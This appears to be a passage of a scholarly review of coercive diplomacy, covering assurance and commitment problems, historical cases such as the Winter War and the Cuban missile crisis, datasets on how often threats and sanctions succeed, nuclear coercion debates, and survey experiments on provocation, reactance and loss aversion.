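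Pauly finds these fears in the disputes over the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and also applies the theory to Japan in 1941. Japan's ambassador, Nomura, offered significant concessions on 28 August, and President Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. Nomura conceded more, and the United States refused again. When talks resumed in November, the United States added ten more demands. According to Pauly, Japan's leaders concluded that the oil embargo would continue whatever they did. But each new demand also meant that Japan would have to give up more to comply fully, so the refusal could reflect a large V as well as a large q, and probably reflected both.

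The Cuban missile crisis is similarly ambiguous. Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left, and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Pauly thinks the pledge mattered more, citing archival research by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali which found that Khrushchev was preparing to settle without the Turkish trade. He counts the pledge as an assurance because invasion was the threatened punishment. But the United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in 1961, before any missiles arrived. The pledge therefore also gave Castro safety he had not had before, which makes it partly an inducement.

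### Conceding a source of power

In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) calls coercive assurance an understudied type of commitment problem. Commitment problems arise when a deal would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Scholars have more often studied the type that concerns the longer term. A target may accept a deal it expects to break down one day, as long as the deal brings relief now. It has much more reason to refuse if what it gives up would help the coercer make the next demand.

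Fearon describes this problem for territory such as the Golan Heights, where a small transfer of land could greatly change the military balance. Suppose a target holds a province worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The target has a 60 percent chance of winning because it holds a fortified ridge. Fighting would inflict losses of 20 on the target and 35 on the coercer. On average, the target would come out of a war with 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40, and the coercer with 0.4 × 100 − 35 = 5.

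The coercer now demands the ridge, which is worth only 10 as land. If the coercer stopped there, both sides would do better than by fighting. But without the ridge, the target's chance of winning a war would fall to 30 percent, and it could expect 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 from fighting. The coercer could then demand everything above that 10. It would be willing to fight for this, since it could expect 0.7 × 100 − 35 = 35 from a war.

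| Outcome | Target keeps | Coercer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer takes the ridge and stops | 90 | 10 |
| War over the ridge | 40 | 5 |
| Coercer takes the ridge, then makes a second demand | 10 | 90 |

If the target gives up the ridge and no further demand follows, it loses 10. If a second demand is certain to follow, V is 90, because it includes everything the target will lose in the later dispute. The target would lose 60 on average in a war now. It would therefore give up the ridge if it were sure there would be no second demand, but it will fight if it thinks one is more than 62.5 percent likely. The coercer would also rather take the ridge and stop than fight for it, but it cannot make the target believe that it will stop.

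Fearon stresses that this mistrust can arise even when each side understands the other perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid war. The target may fear further demands rather than a later attack, because a threat will be enough to extract the next concession once the balance has shifted.

A target that halts a programme while its rival continues is in a similar position, even though it hands nothing over. Fearon discusses 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avert an attack, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

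A state can have good reason to make a concession that weakens it, as Fearon (1996) shows in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. He models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where the current division determines the odds in a future war. Robert Powell had treated the problem as one of timing, in which one state chooses when to stop conceding and fight while the other chooses when to stop demanding. In Fearon's model, the states also bargain over how much land changes hands. If they can divide it as finely as they like, and small transfers change the odds only slightly, they never fight. When the concession is small enough, the target's slight loss of strength is outweighed by the benefit of keeping its remaining land in peace for another period.

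The target may still lose nearly everything through a series of small concessions if modest gains in territory greatly improve a state's military chances. If such gains improve them only a little, the two sides approach a stable division. War becomes possible when a concession suddenly shifts the odds, as with the ridge, or when the two sides cannot divide what they are bargaining over. The more weight a government gives to the future, the smaller the indivisible concession it will fight to avoid.

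Weapons programmes can involve both kinds of concession. A state can agree to run fewer enrichment machines each year, but giving up its last few warheads may remove in one step whatever was deterring an attack. A coercer can sometimes ease the problem by limiting what it gains. The target would lose less strength if the two sides demolished the forts and left the ridge empty than if the coercer's troops moved in. Fearon pointed out in an earlier article that a state whose power is growing may benefit from limiting that power, because this can avert a preventive attack.

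### Reputation and the Winter War

Even a concession with no military value can invite further demands, because other governments learn from it. Treisman (2004) sets out the usual argument against appeasement, that giving in to one challenger damages a state's reputation for resolve. The danger is greatest when there are many potential challengers. The loss of reputation belongs in L rather than V, because a target whose programme is destroyed by force loses the programme but keeps its reputation for resisting. Increasing d therefore does not offset L.

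In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses reputation to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. A coercer that recognises how yielding will damage its target's reputation can compensate with a side payment or a smaller demand. Sechser argues that strong coercers tend to underestimate this damage and therefore offer too little.

The two-round version of Sechser's bargaining model shows how the cost arises. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 100 and each side has an even chance of winning a war. A tough target would lose 10 from the fighting itself and a weak one would lose 30, and the coercer does not know which kind it faces. If there will be no later dispute, the weak target expects 50 − 30 = 20 from war, so it will give up as much as 80. The tough target expects 40, so it will give up no more than 60.

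Now suppose that a second dispute may follow, and that both sides give it half the weight of the first. A target that yields to a large demand reveals that it is weak, so the coercer will demand 80 next time. By fighting, a weak target can pass for a tough one and face a demand of only 60. That saves it 20 in the second dispute, which is worth 10 now. A weak target will therefore refuse any opening demand above 70, although it would accept up to 80 if there were no second dispute. L is 10, and the coercer must reduce its demand or compensate the target by that amount.

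L also grows with the coercer's strength. If the coercer could do 50% more damage, a tough target would lose 15 in a war and a weak one 45. A weak target that passed for tough would then save 30 in the second dispute, and L would be 15. Overlooking reputation is therefore a larger mistake for a strong coercer than for a weak one.

Sechser's main example is again the Finnish refusal of 1939, which led to the Winter War. Stalin wanted to avoid that war because it could distract him from the larger conflict in Europe and might bring in Britain, France or the United States. He offered a larger but less valuable stretch of Karelian forest in exchange for the land he wanted, and the Finns still refused.

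Sechser argues that Stalin offered Finland too little because he underestimated what yielding would do to its reputation. Fearon emphasises the strategic value of the islands that Stalin demanded. The Finns feared he would use them to press for more, especially after what he had just done in the Baltic states. If Fearon is right, the forest Stalin offered was the wrong kind of compensation, because it could not replace the defences Finland would give up. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a Finnish government worried about either danger would have refused the same terms. Finland's leaders also debated at length how much risk they could bear, so some doubt about the threat itself may have contributed to the refusal.

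Finland lost the war but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Stalin might have treated Finland differently, but the Finns had good reason to fear what would follow a concession.

### Why punish a target that has complied?

Many scholars leave q out of their models because they assume that a coercer will not take on the burden of punishing a target that has complied. Bombing is expensive and takes lives, and an embargo deprives exporters of customers. Survey experiments suggest that a state that breaks its promises will also find it harder to persuade its next target.

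This argument holds when one government controls the punishment, has a single demand, can see that the target has met it, and would suffer from carrying out the threat. It is stronger for deterrence than for compellence, because a deterrer only has to keep doing nothing. Pauly also expects threats to carry more assurance between states of similar power, because either side can punish the other for breaking the bargain.

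A target that concedes may still be punished if the concession reduces what the coercer would lose by attacking. Suppose a coercer would gain 30 by crippling an old enemy. While the enemy is well armed, the coercer would lose 50 in an attack, so it holds back. If the enemy disarms and that loss falls to 10, the coercer gains by attacking. Pauly notes that American and British air power helped to topple Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, eight years after Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme. A coercer may also punish a target that has conceded as a warning to others. In 1975, after Cambodia released the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger still urged air strikes to deter others from taking hostages.

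Once punishment has begun, the coercer has to act to stop it. Lifting an embargo may require a vote in the legislature and expose a leader to the charge of weakness, while leaving it in place requires no action. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller, which found that armed groups attacked civilians less often after the International Criminal Court indicted people linked to them, but that attacks returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. The groups may have hoped that restraint would get the indictments lifted, then given up. Or they may have realised that the court had little power to arrest anyone and stopped believing the threat.

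Coercers seldom break their promises openly. Pauly attributes this partly to a selection effect. Targets that expect betrayal do not comply, so the coercers they trust least rarely get the chance to betray them. The scarcity of broken promises is therefore weak evidence that a wary target would have been safe if it had complied.

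## How often threats have worked: the statistical record

Most published counts find that threats by powerful states fail more often than they succeed. Pauly cites three counts of American threats, which put the success rate at 18, 29 and 31 percent, and a fourth count in which coercers stronger than their targets succeeded 36 percent of the time. He also cites an average of 35 percent that Alexander Downes calculated across the major studies. The figures are similar, but the studies counted different things.

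### Three counts of American threats

The 18 percent comes from *Force without War* (1978), in which Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan studied occasions from 1946 to 1975 when the United States moved or used its armed forces to influence another government. Sending a fleet towards a coast could count even if no one had made an explicit demand. Some of the failures may therefore involve targets that did not know what the United States wanted.

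The 29 percent figure comes from George and Simons, who counted two clear successes in seven crises. A third success would have raised the rate to 43 percent.

Robert Art put the success rate at 31 percent in *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), a volume he edited with Patrick Cronin. Its cases are mostly American attempts of the 1990s, including those over Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and North Korea. Art counts a success if the target gave way to threats or limited force before a full-scale war. A success can thus include a short bombing campaign, though under a stricter definition the threat would have failed once the bombing began. The United States had no rival superpower in those years and seldom had much at stake, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a coercer that believes itself in danger would succeed.

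Success rates based on so few cases depend heavily on how scholars judge each one. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force so easy for the United States to use that threatening it no longer proves resolve. She found that American threats succeeded in six of eleven Cold War cases (55 percent) but only two of eight later ones (25 percent). In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser disputes three of the six Cold War successes. He finds no evidence that a rumoured nuclear ultimatum of 1953 reached China. He argues that breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, not the American fleet, stopped Syria's tanks in 1970. He also notes that in 1973, after heavy American bombing, North Vietnam signed nearly the same agreement it had accepted three months earlier, then conquered the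 South two years later.

Without those three cases, the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent and the contrast disappears. Sechser claims only that the three are too ambiguous to support a theory, not that they were certainly failures. Even with Chamberlain's own coding, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

### Sechser's 210 threats

The 36 percent comes from a much larger collection, the 210 episodes that Sechser (2011) identified in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. In each, one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser left out deterrent threats, threats between states already at war, and cases where the coercer had already seized what it wanted. He included bluffs and ultimatums that the coercer hoped the target would reject, because the target could not be sure at the time which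 threats were sincere.

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent. A partial concession counts as a failure here, although Pauly would call it a success. Full compliance counts even if it came only after the coercer had used some force, but changes of behaviour unrelated to the threat do not. Iran released its American embassy hostages in 1981, for example, but Sechser does not credit the American military threat of 1979, which had faded by then.

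In an earlier dataset, Petersen (1986) counted every war between states as a failed compellent threat. He therefore listed Egypt and Syria as unsuccessful coercers in 1973, though they attacked Israel by surprise without first making any demands. This coding rule makes threats look less effective than they are.

| Threats in Sechser's data | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
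| Coercer spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Coercer spends less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Coercer mobilises or stages a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Nuclear coercer, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other pairings | 177 | 45.8% |

Surprisingly, weaker coercers do better. Sechser's models point to two reasons. Strong coercers make riskier demands, and Sechser expects them to underestimate how much yielding harms a target's reputation. But a weak state that threatens a strong one is in serious trouble if the target refuses, so it will probably do so only when it wants something small or has good reason to think the target will not fight. These simple comparisons cannot separate the effect of strength from the effect of choosing safer disputes.

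The same caution applies to the finding that threats succeeded four times as often when accompanied by a show of force. We would expect this if mobilising raises p, the chance of punishment. But governments that care deeply about an issue are also more likely to mobilise, and they may be more willing to do whatever else it takes to win. A newer Stanford dissertation, *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to list every compellent mobilisation and verbal threat by an American president since 1970. Its results cast doubt on the standard theories of costly signals and on theories of reputation and assurances.

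Sechser's overall success rate gives some support to Schelling's claim that compellence is harder than deterrence. Huth (1988) found that deterrent threats to protect another state succeeded about 59 percent of the time, and Danilovic (2002) found a rate of 50 percent among great powers. Sechser calls the comparison tentative because governments may issue the two kinds of threat in very different circumstances.

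### Economic sanctions

The best-known sanctions dataset has produced an even wider disagreement. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. They gave each case two scores from one to four, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a result of nine or more as a success. A case with two threes therefore counts as a success, but a complete victory doesn't if the sanctions' contribution scored only two. Forty cases, or 35 percent, met the threshold.

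Pape re-examined those forty cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, which lowers the success rate to about 4 percent. He concluded that force had settled eighteen of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were not properly economic sanctions, and that three were unclear.

Much of the gap arises because Pape asked whether sanctions could replace military force, while Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped. Suppose a target would lose 60 by complying, and expects to lose 40 from sanctions and another 40 from air strikes if it refuses. Only the two threats together outweigh the loss from complying. Hufbauer and his colleagues could credit the sanctions with a share of that success, while Pape would credit the air strikes. Pape's question is the right one for a government choosing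 between sanctions and war, but a government that plans to combine them would learn more from Hufbauer's count.

If the target never did what the coercer demanded, as in the eight cases without a concession, the case is not a success, whatever combination of causes was at work. Counting those eight as failures and excluding the six cases that did not involve sanctions leaves 26 successes out of 109, or 24 percent. This figure does not yet account for what force contributed.

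### Demands for territory, regime change and survival

An average success rate combines minor demands, such as a tariff cut, with major ones, such as giving up a province. Haun tried to separate the cases by what the target stood to lose. His 2010 dataset contains 116 crises from 1918 to 2003 in which a great power confronted a state that it could invade but that could not invade it. Coercion succeeded in just over half of them. He argues that it failed mostly when giving in would have endangered the survival of the state, its regime or its leader, and the target still had the means to resist.

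Haun's rate is higher than Sechser's 36 percent for stronger coercers partly because they count different cases. Sechser calls a coercer stronger if it spends more on its military than the target does, while Haun includes only coercers able to conquer the target. Haun also includes crises in which the great power used limited force without first making the kind of explicit threat Sechser looks for.

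Haun's finding that weak states yielded to great powers more often than not also bears on Pauly's assurance dilemma. If targets always feared that one concession would lead to another demand, they should hardly ever yield to great powers, which are the hardest to restrain. Haun thinks great powers have largely overcome this mistrust by working through coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, trading concessions step by step, and helping the target's leader save face. Pauly recommends some similar measures, so the two disagree more about how often coercers manage mistrust than about whether it matters.

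Sechser's categories allow only a rough check on Haun's claim about survival. Territory was at issue in 123 of the 210 episodes, but that category includes demands for a state's homeland as well as demands to withdraw troops from a disputed border area, which a government may find much easier to accept. Only 23 episodes involved demands to replace a leader or regime, including Germany's 1938 demand that Austria give cabinet posts to particular people.

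Some demands for a ruler's removal have worked. American threats helped end the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961, and Haiti's military rulers gave up power in 1994 with an American invasion force on its way. In both cases the country survived and the outgoing rulers could leave alive. A ruler who expects trial or execution has much less reason to go. These cases show that a regime may comply even when a threat endangers its survival. They do not refute Haun, because neither country could have held out for long against the United States.

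### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Nuclear states can threaten almost unlimited harm, but in Sechser's data non-nuclear targets complied fully with a nuclear coercer only six times in 33. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), applies a stricter test to the same 210 threats. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, explains that a threat counted as a success only if the target complied before the coercer had to use force. By this test, nuclear-armed coercers did no better than others, even when they had nuclear superiority.

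Sechser and Fuhrmann think such threats lack credibility. A coercer's own survival is seldom at stake, its conventional forces could usually achieve the same goal, and using a nuclear weapon to change the status quo would provoke worldwide outrage. In the compliance condition, C is enormous but p is close to zero.

Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion. In twenty crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Drawing on Schelling's idea of a competition in risk-taking, he argues that the superior side will run a greater risk of war because it can do more damage than it would suffer. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal studied 36 crises involving at least one nuclear state. They found that nuclear states had an advantage over non-nuclear opponents, but the advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had nuclear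 weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, compare these studies and criticize both camps.

The results differ partly because a state can win a crisis by deterring an attack, without making its opponent comply with any demand. Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal took their cases from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a catalogue of dangerous confrontations. By Sechser's count, only 27 percent of its crises correspond to a compellent threat in his data. Nuclear superiority could therefore help states win crises without helping them compel opponents.

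None of these studies isolates nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser found that only 12 percent of nuclear states' demands in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data came with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. The share was 17 percent in Kroenig's data and 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's. They also searched for nuclear threats made since 1945 to back a compellent demand, and found ten. Three plausibly worked: the American threat to drop more atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the American alert during the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

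The success rate of three in ten is uncertain because, with so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Downes and Glaser hesitate to call two of the failures nuclear threats because they were so vague or badly executed, and without those two the rate is three in eight. Scholars also disagree about which threats succeeded. In 1956 the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks to make Britain and France leave the Suez Canal. Sechser records a success because France left, but Downes and Glaser record a failure because they think it left for other reasons.

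Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that US nuclear threats succeeded over Cuba and that Soviet threats had limited success against China, but they regard both as exceptions to a general rule that nuclear blackmail fails. Downes and Glaser consider two or three successes a large share of so few cases. They argue that a nuclear threat becomes believable when the coercer has a great deal at stake and no adequate conventional option. Both camps agree that these conditions are rare. The average success rates therefore mostly describe coercers with modest stakes, and they are least informative about a coercer that thinks its survival is in danger.

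### Threats that never become cases

All of these success rates leave out targets that changed course before anyone threatened them, and disputes in which the coercer decided a threat was not worth making. Suppose 100 governments would each start a forbidden programme if they expected no opposition. Fifty are so vulnerable to sanctions that the prospect alone would deter them from starting. Another 20 would start but give up when the coercer demanded it. The remaining 30 would persist whatever the coercer did.

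| What happens | Public threats | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects a threat, so all 100 start and the coercer threatens them all | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| The 50 vulnerable governments foresee the threat and never start | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| The 50 never start, and the coercer does not bother to threaten 20 of the stubborn ones | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| The 50 never start, and 20 others give up after a private warning | 30 | 0 | 0% |

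In every row of the table, 70 governments end up without a programme, yet the recorded success rate ranges from zero to 70 percent. A low rate may mean that threats are useless, or that they work so well that only the most determined governments test them. A high rate may mean that the coercer chose easy targets. The third row, for example, does not show how one of the stubborn governments would react.

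Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that something like the second row has happened with nuclear weapons. American laws of the late 1970s made sanctions against countries seeking the bomb much more likely. After that, he finds, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security became less likely to start a weapons programme. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with less to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed would therefore make the policy look like a failure, because it leaves out the states that the threat deterred.

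Miller argues that sanctions worked better for deterrence than for compellence, and that they did little to halt nuclear programmes already under way. The deterrent effect is hard to isolate, because many of the states that depended most on the United States also had its military protection, and so had less need of a bomb. Sechser points out that nobody can be sure a seemingly deterred state ever intended to act. Compellence is easier to assess in this respect, since a coercer is unlikely to demand something the target was about to give up anyway.

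Private successes, as in the fourth row, are even harder to find. More than 90 percent of Sechser's episodes were reported in the news at the time. Governments that give in to a private threat have good reason to keep it out of the news, so his collection probably includes too few of these cases.

Selection can even make something that strengthens deterrence appear to weaken it. Sechser cites Fearon's analysis of deterrence, in which a state decides whether to challenge a country that a great power has promised to protect. An alliance shows that the protector cares, so most potential challengers stay away. Those that go ahead despite the alliance are unusually determined, and deterrence often fails against them. A researcher who looks only at the resulting crises will find alliances associated with failed deterrence, even though they prevented many other crises.

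Downes and Glaser apply similar reasoning to nuclear threats. If a government can see that a dispute might become nuclear, it will drop out early unless it is strong or cares a great deal about the issue. The two sides that remain are therefore fairly evenly matched, and neither the size of their arsenals nor their known interests will predict which of them gives way. The outcome depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. A surprise threat is different, because the target had no chance to drop out. Japan did not know in July 1945 that it faced an atomic bomb, so the nuclear balance could affect its decision directly.

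They doubt, however, that many states have quietly made concessions to avoid a nuclear threat. A target can usually wait to see whether the threat arrives and give in then, so it gains little by conceding early. Miller's states had more to gain by conceding early, because a government that starts a weapons programme may spend years and a lot of money on it before sanctions force it to stop. Selection effects should therefore be larger for slow, expensive programmes than for sudden crises.

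### Great powers and new technology

Only 20 of the 242 coercer–target pairs in Sechser's data consist of two major powers. They include Japanese demands on the Soviet Union in the 1930s, German threats to Britain and France in 1939, and the American confrontations with the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and a submarine base there in 1970. If eight of the 20 had succeeded, the underlying success rate could plausibly be between 19 and 64 percent. Conditions also varied greatly, since some of these states risked nuclear retaliation and others fought before nuclear weapons existed.

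The subject of the demand also matters. Most of these threats concerned land, or policies whose value both governments could judge from experience. When two great powers dispute a new technology, neither knows how much military or economic power it will bring, and each may revise its estimate as the technology develops. The target's V, its loss from complying, could double during the negotiations. Sechser's data record the subject of each demand but not how much the target believed it would lose by complying.

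They also describe the outcome of a single episode, while a demand to limit research would require the target to keep complying for years. A government that agreed under pressure and secretly resumed work two years later would still count as a success. Sechser's data exclude export controls and other economic measures because he counts only threats of military force. The sanctions datasets include economic pressure, but mostly by large economies against much smaller ones, which could do little to retaliate.

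Possessing a new technology may also give a state influence before it threatens anyone. Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that acquiring nuclear weapons has by itself led other states to make concessions. Downes and Glaser are sceptical, because three of the four examples are concessions by allies. In the fourth, the United States recognised the People's Republic of China some years after China's first nuclear test, but Washington also wanted China's help against the Soviet Union.

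## Experiments on how people answer threats

Experiments can avoid the selection effects that distort the historical record, because the experimenter randomly chooses who reads about a threat and keeps the rest of the story the same. In most experiments on coercion, members of the public read about an invented crisis and say what their government should do.

### Provocation

In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call it "provocation" when threats or force increase a target's resolve instead of reducing it. In February 2016 they surveyed 1,761 Americans, recruited from a website that pays people for small tasks. Everyone read about a dispute with China over whether American forces may operate in the East China Sea. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read about one of four incidents or none.

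| Incident | Would use force to assert the American claim |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Chinese plane makes close passes and nearly hits an American one | 46% |
| The same passes end in a collision that kills the American pilot | 58% |
| China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% |
| An American pilot dies in a storm on a routine exercise | no clear change from 40% |

The shoot-down also raised the share who would accept at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 percent, and the share who would accept some American deaths from 27 to 38 percent. People who read about it expected about ten more American deaths to follow than people who read about no incident. They thought standing firm would be more dangerous, yet were more willing to do it. This conflicts with the simplest version of bargaining theory, in which raising the expected harm from defiance makes a target more likely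 to give in.

The shoot-down might have hardened opinion by revealing that China was more hostile than people had thought. The collision scenario tests this explanation, because the Chinese pilot takes similar risks in both versions and whether anyone dies depends only on luck. Readers of the two versions judged China's intentions and strength about the same, yet their support for force differed by 12 points. Willingness to accept economic losses rose from 58 to 66 percent. Tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war also rose, but those increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

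The storm tests whether people just want to justify a loss already suffered, and it had no detectable effect on resolve. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that harm from a rival puts a country's reputation and honour at stake. People who read about the shoot-down or the collision cared more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less about avoiding war. These concerns add to L, the loss from the act of conceding.

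The evidence is strong for harm already done but weaker for threats, because nobody in the scenario offers the United States a way to avoid the harm by complying. The near-collision comes closest to a threat without harm, and it raised support for force by only six points. With roughly 350 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Sechser found that threats succeeded more often when the coercer staged a show of force, but a show of force need not kill anyone. A coercer that carries out a small attack to prove it is serious may raise both p and L.

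Dafoe and colleagues also reviewed historical incidents, which seemed more provocative when they were fatal, public, insulting or deliberate, and when no apology followed. This could help explain why governments often make demands privately and seldom state a threat outright. The experiment did not test these factors separately, so it does not show how much a private channel or an apology would help.

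Provocation can also make signals of resolve more credible, according to the bargaining model in Cho, Haynes and Yoder's *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (2024). A simple example shows how this might work. Suppose a coercer gains 50 if the target yields. If the target refuses, a resolved coercer loses 20 and a bluffer, which has to back down, loses 60. When the chance of refusal is 40 percent, both gain on average by making the threat, the bluffer by 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6. If the threat angers the target and raises the chance of refusal to 60 percent, the bluffer expects to lose 16, while the resolved coercer still expects to gain 8. Only the resolved coercer then makes the threat, so the target learns that it is serious, but the threat is also more likely to fail.

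### Reactance

People may resist a demand even when no one has harmed them and no other rival is watching. Psychologists call the urge to restore a threatened freedom "reactance". According to the handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (2026), Brehm's 1966 theory rests on the assumptions that people believe they are free to do certain things and that they are often motivated to win back a freedom that someone threatens or removes. They can want it back even if they had little desire to use it. A government that was thinking of closing a weapons programme might therefore keep it open because a rival had demanded the closure.

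To isolate reactance, a researcher could tell one group that they will lose 50 if they continue because the market has changed, and another that a rival will make them lose 50 if they continue. If more people in the second group carry on, the size of the loss cannot explain the difference. The comparison of the storm and the collision also suggests reactance, since a pilot dies in both but only the death caused by a rival hardened opinion. But that death had already happened and was not a penalty for refusing a demand. National honour could also explain the result as well as reactance does.

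Much of the evidence on reactance comes from less dangerous settings. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, because earlier findings on how reactance affects persuasion conflicted. Someone who ignores a bossy leaflet about smoking faces no punishment from whoever wrote it, so we cannot learn from such studies how much resistance would remain under a severe threat. Suppose a target values a programme at 60 and resentment adds 10 to the loss from giving it up. An expected punishment of 65 would fail, but one of 100 would still succeed.

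### Assurances

Experiments agree better with bargaining theory on whether a target will comply when it expects further pressure even if it gives in. For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. The respondents played policy advisers in an imagined crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens "active measures" if it refuses. China's leader also says he looks forward to peaceful relations.

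The researchers varied two details at random. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others read that the United States was. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist when China had kept an agreement with a third country. This record lowered average resolve by about 0.25 on a four-point scale, while Chinese military superiority lowered it by about 0.20. The kept agreement mattered about as much to them as the regional balance of power.

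Respondents also rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused and how likely it was to do so even if the United States complied. These ratings correspond roughly to p and q. Chinese superiority raised the rating for refusal by about 0.45 and the rating for compliance by about 0.21. China's good record lowered the rating for compliance by about 0.35 and had no detectable effect on the rating for refusal. The experiment supports Pauly's point that strength weakens a coercer's assurances as well as strengthening its threats. It also suggests that a coercer can become more trustworthy without seeming less likely to punish defiance.

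In this crisis, greater strength helped China overall, but Cebul and colleagues warn that it might not do so elsewhere. The typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so p had plenty of room to rise. If the punishment is 100 and more military power raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 and q from 0.2 to 0.3, the incentive to comply, 100 × (p − q), rises from 30 to 40. If p starts at 0.95 instead, it can rise only to 1, and the same increase in q lowers the incentive from 75 to 70.

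The experiment compares a coercer that kept its agreement with one that pressed for more. It had no group that read nothing about Vietnam, so it cannot show whether restraint reassured people or the renewed pressure alarmed them. All participants also faced a threat, so the study does not show whether the threat itself made people more or less willing to comply.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. It is one explanation for the endowment effect, in which people want more for something they own than they would have paid to get it. When experimenters give coffee mugs to half of a class, the new owners typically ask about twice as much for them as their classmates offer.

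Loss aversion makes both the punishment and the concession seem worse, so it does not always favour defiance. Suppose losses count double, and a target that refuses to give up a programme worth 60 faces an even chance of a punishment of 100. The expected punishment counts as 2 × 50 = 100. If the target already has the programme, giving it up counts as a loss of 120, so it defies. If it only hopes to build the programme, giving it up is a missed gain of 60, so it complies. An inducement is a gain and counts only at face value. Offering 15 to the target that already has the programme raises its total incentive to comply to 115, which is still less than the loss of 120.

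People also often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Many would rather take a 70 percent chance of losing 100 than lose 60 for sure, although the gamble loses more on average. Complying with a threat usually means a certain loss, while defying it leaves some chance of avoiding loss. A target that thinks this way may defy a threat that should have been enough to make it comply.

There is much less evidence that governments behave like the mug owners. Experienced traders show the endowment effect less than most people, perhaps because they see their goods as things to exchange. Governments seldom build weapons programmes to trade them away, though one that keeps a programme as a bargaining chip might behave more like a trader. The historical record fits the theory, since military threats and the nuclear sanctions Miller studied both seem to have worked better as deterrence than as compellence.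 But the selection effect Miller describes would produce the same pattern even without loss aversion.

It is also unclear what a government counts as already its own. A state that expects to have a powerful new weapon in two years may see a demand to stop developing it as losing something it already has. Its resistance would then depend on how confident it was of succeeding, as well as on what it had built.

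### Leaders, publics and wargames

The main objection to the survey experiments is that the people in them do not run governments. Leaders have advisers and secret information, and they must live with the result. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that experienced decision-makers are more patient than the average citizen, better at anticipating an opponent's moves, and less inclined to gamble to avoid a loss. They argue that assurances should therefore matter to leaders too, since judging an assurance requires thinking ahead. They got similar results among the respondents who most resembled policy-makers, but those respondents had no more responsibility for the outcome than anyone else surveyed.

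The same research gives a reason to expect leaders to be less easily provoked. In October 1962, President Kennedy faced much the same event as people in the shoot-down group when Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. His commanders pressed him to strike back, but he held off and offered Khrushchev a deal. His restraint shows that a leader can resist pressure to retaliate, though one case does not show how other leaders would react.

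Public anger can still limit what a leader is able to concede. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, studied this in China with two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, which uses events outside the researchers' control. They found that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they fail to act tough. This suggests that leaders help create the pressure they later face. A government that wants to keep the option of conceding can choose to say little about a threat, which is easier if the coercer made it privately.

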